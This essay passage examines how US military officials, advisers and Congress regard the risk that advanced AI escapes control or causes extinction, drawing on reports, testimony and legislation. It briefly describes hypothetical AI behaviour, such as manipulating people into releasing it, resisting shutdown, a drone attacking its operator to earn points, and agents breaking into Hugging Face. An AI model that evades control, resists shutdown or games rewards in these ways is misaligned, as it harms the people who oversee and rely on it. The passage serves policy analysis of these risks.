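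Sullivan thought the best reason to plan for this was the cost of wrongly assuming that it wouldn't happen. That argument also needs some estimate of the odds, because otherwise it would justify preparing for any sufficiently bad disaster, however unlikely. He cited an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, whose participants thought superintelligent AI was more likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. People who attend such a conference probably worry about catastrophes more than most experts do.

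His second premise, that AI will develop without limits, is the weakest. Controlling a superintelligence would require giving it goals that stayed right in every future situation, which he thought would take "godlike omniscience". Cutting the machine off from all networks wouldn't be enough either, because it might manipulate someone into letting it out. His examples were the film *Ex Machina* and the series *Westworld*. These are fair reasons to doubt that anyone could guarantee control, but Sullivan assumed that control would fail, which is a much stronger claim.

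The third premise was that companies would build advanced AI before any government, because they had more money, more freedom to combine ideas and huge numbers of users whose activity would improve their systems. It has held up very well, better than anything JASON predicted about AGI.

Fourth, Sullivan argued that these companies' interests would differ from the country's. They sell worldwide and answer to shareholders, so he thought it highly unlikely that Washington could steer their research away from superintelligence. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon only partly fits his argument. Anthropic did refuse the government's terms, but the dispute was about how the military could use a model, and neither side was trying to stop research.

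Finally, Sullivan argued that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without malice. It might compete with people for resources, like the strawberry-picking robot in Elon Musk's joke, which would cover the world in strawberry fields. Or it might defend itself after deciding, perhaps from a single interaction, that humans threatened its survival. Sullivan called such a machine "sentient", but his argument doesn't depend on that. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had a reason to attack its operator simply because he kept it from earning points.

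Sullivan described extinction as "a possibility, if not yet a probability", with a disclaimer that the views were his own. One student's essay isn't evidence of how many officers agreed with him, but it shows that someone at the Army's own college took the fear seriously in the year when headlines reported that the military's scientists had dismissed it, and that the college was willing to publish his essay.

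### Warnings from advisers

In November 2022, the State Department gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the company interviewed more than 200 people, including government employees and staff of leading AI companies, and delivered a 247-page warning in February 2024.

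Gladstone described two dangers. One was that people would use AI for catastrophic attacks, for example with biological weapons or swarms of robots. The other was that advanced AI might escape its makers' control and "behave adversarially to human beings by default". Gladstone thought the worst case could be an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

It recommended that Congress make it a crime to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and suggested that the limit could be just above the amount used to train GPT-4. It also recommended that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' inner workings, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Gregory Allen, the former Pentagon AI official, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training.

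Gladstone had a commercial interest in some of its advice, since it recommended spending heavily on educating officials about AI, which was its business. The State Department's disclaimer means the report isn't evidence of the government's opinion. Officials' responses before the contract are better evidence. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. They told TIME that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said dealing with them was another team's or department's job. In late 2021 the brothers found a State Department bureau, responsible for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, that was willing to take on the subject.

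Senators heard a calmer version in March 2025. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. He divided the dangers of AGI into five:

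| Problem | What could happen | Does the AI act against its operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind | No |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find or large numbers more useful than precision | No |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons, including computer viruses | No |
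| Artificial entities | An AGI acts independently, and in the extreme case resists people's attempts to turn it off | Yes |
| Instability | Countries racing to build AGI misjudge each other, and one attacks first | No |

On the second problem, Mitre argued that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it, so the country that builds AGI first could lose ground to one that makes better use of it. The fifth problem could occur even if AGI never arrives. A government that believes its rival will have an unbeatable weapon next year has a reason to attack this year, even if the belief is false.

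Only the fourth problem resembles a machine revolt, and Mitre gave it no special priority. He didn't predict extinction or estimate the chance of any of these outcomes, and he spoke for himself, not for RAND. In a video that accompanied the testimony, he said the government should have plans ready for a loss-of-control scenario. Like JASON, he thought the arrival date of AGI was uncertain. But while JASON had discounted the fears because AGI was remote, Mitre thought it was plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, to plan for now.

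Staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, went further in November 2025. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warned in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a powerful AI outside human control could threaten the United States on the same scale as a hostile country. They called this a blind spot in defence planning, which assumes that every enemy is human. Deterrence works by threatening something the enemy values, and they said a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

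Generous and his colleagues wrote about a danger to one country, which is not an existential threat in the strict sense. They also thought AI did not yet enable small groups to threaten society's survival. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so the paper shows concern among people who design nuclear weapons but is not evidence of the Pentagon's view.

The Federation of American Scientists has changed its emphasis too. In 2017 its newsletter suggested that a robot revolt might always remain fiction. In September 2025 it held a forum at the US Capitol for about 80 people from government, industry and research, where loss of control was one of the main subjects. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes government planning as fragmented and mostly concerned with existing systems, without robust contingency plans for more dangerous ones.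 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped fund and organise the forum, so the guests may have been more worried than a typical group of officials.

### Two former insiders

In October 2025, Politico Magazine published an interview under a headline about why AI was "terrifying the American military". That headline exaggerates in the opposite direction from those of 2017.

In a Politico Magazine interview, *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’* (2025), Mieke Eoyang, deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy under President Biden, talked at length about the risks from the Pentagon's own staff. People with access to secrets have leaked them before, sometimes just to win an argument on a video game server, and AI would let them find and copy far more. A foreign spy posing as an employee could do the same. She also worried that military staff with access to weapons could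 develop "AI psychosis", losing touch with reality through long conversations with a chatbot.

Eoyang also said that people already tend to escalate conflicts, and that models trained on human writing will do the same but faster unless engineers correct for it. But she thought commercial chatbots could be too restrained for the military, since a model that refuses to discuss killing is of limited use to people whose job includes planning for it. She never mentioned extinction or a machine with aims of its own, so the interview is evidence that a well-informed former official worried a great deal about military AI, but mostly about other risks.

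Retired Admiral Mike Mullen took a position much closer to Sullivan's. Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking post in the US armed forces, from 2007 to 2011. In October 2025, he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

That is a striking demand from someone who spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, because a ban would mean giving up a possible advantage. But the statement's preamble listed several concerns, including unemployment, lost freedoms, national security and human extinction, and his signature doesn't show which mattered most to him. He had also left the military 14 years earlier. His signature suggests that at least one person with senior military experience takes the danger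 seriously, but it's weak evidence of what serving commanders think.

### Congress tells the Pentagon to plan for AGI

The biggest institutional change came from Congress, where a senator introduced a bill in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Congress Docket's *S. 2604* lists the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs, and the services' second-ranking officers and several under secretaries among the members.

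By December, negotiators had put a version of it into the yearly defence bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. This version had a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The bill became law on 18 December 2025, and section 1535 gave the secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. According to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a summary from a Georgetown University project, the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

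The committee has to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and write policies for adopting advanced systems and reducing their risks. Lawfare points out that these duties extend to AGI, although the act doesn't define it, which leaves the committee a lot of freedom. It can choose a demanding definition, decide that AGI is far away and focus on existing models, but if it counts any system that can do most office work, it may have to address AGI in the next budget.

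The law is good evidence that Congress no longer regards AGI as science fiction. It's less clear what the law shows about the Pentagon, because organisations don't usually need a statute to make them study something that already worries them. Section 1535 covers adoption as well as risk, so the committee isn't purely a response to danger. A member could do everything the law requires while thinking of AGI mainly as something to get before China does. The official who commissioned JASON's study in 2016 was likewise interested in AGI because it might be useful.

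### What the White House has done

As commander-in-chief, President Trump can order the armed forces to act on his view of AI, whatever officers think privately. In September 2026, he refused to slow AI development, signed a voluntary accord with technology companies on controlling advanced AI, and agreed to talks with China on the subject.

None of these is a military policy. The refusal is a political position on the whole industry, the accord concerns how companies run themselves, and the dialogue is diplomacy. Together they are also mixed evidence of how seriously the president takes the danger. A president who saw no danger would have little need for an accord or a dialogue about it, but one who thought extinction was a serious possibility would presumably be more willing to slow down.

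Trump's June memorandum on national security is more relevant, because it binds the Pentagon. It requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable, so the government officially accepts that loss of control should be prevented. That doesn't necessarily mean the government expects a catastrophe, because the memorandum would make just as much sense if Trump had only ordinary malfunctions in mind.

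### False, someone else's job, or outweighed?

Pentagon rules and strategies cover malfunction, enemies and speed at length but contain very little about human extinction. This has at least three possible explanations. Pentagon leaders may think the danger isn't real. They may think it is real but is the responsibility of another part of government or of AI companies. Or they may think there is some risk but that falling behind China would be worse.

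JASON's report is the best-known evidence for the first explanation, but it was advice from outside scientists. More recently, in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, The Next Web reported remarks by the Pentagon's chief technology officer under the headline *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. If the headline is fair, a senior official has now taken the position that the press attributed to the military in 2017. But headlines on this subject have often been misleading, and the official may have been rejecting the policy that came with the warning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who defended Anthropic, is also sceptical about extinction.

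Other evidence suggests that some in the military have taken the danger seriously. General Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in 2017 that the distant danger of uncontrollable robots already needed attention.

The Harris brothers' experience fits the second explanation best. Officials agreed with them about the risks and then sent them to another office. They briefed officials from across the government, so their story isn't specifically about the Pentagon, and it comes from people who were looking for a customer. But it is believable, because Washington divides this work among agencies. The State Department paid for the study of extinction, an Energy Department laboratory wrote about rogue AI, and private companies build the models. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so its drafters had no reason to discuss a superintelligence in a company's data centre. The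 Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons therefore don't show whether the people who wrote them feared AGI.

This explanation is weaker since Congress passed section 1535, which makes planning for AGI partly the Pentagon's job. The Pentagon can still argue that other agencies should lead.

Secretary Hegseth's January memo supports the third explanation, because he ranked the risk of imperfect alignment below that of moving too slowly, which implies he thinks the risk exists. But he never defined "imperfect alignment", and if he meant only chatbots that give sloppy answers, he may not believe in the larger danger at all. The officers in Lushenko's survey who supported weapons they didn't fully trust made a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale.

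Each of these explanations probably applies to someone in the Pentagon. A lawyer drafting weapons rules, a technology chief and a secretary in a hurry can leave extinction out of a document for different reasons. The weapons rules have a narrow purpose, so the most natural explanation for their omission is that extinction is someone else's job. The current leadership either thinks the danger isn't real or thinks other concerns outweigh it, and their public statements don't show which.

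The steering committee's report could help show what officials think, if Congress or the Pentagon publishes it. If officials think the danger is imaginary, they would probably write mostly about what AGI could do for the United States or its enemies. If they think it is another agency's responsibility, they might name that agency. If they accept the risk because of China, they ought to be able to estimate its size and explain why it is worth taking.
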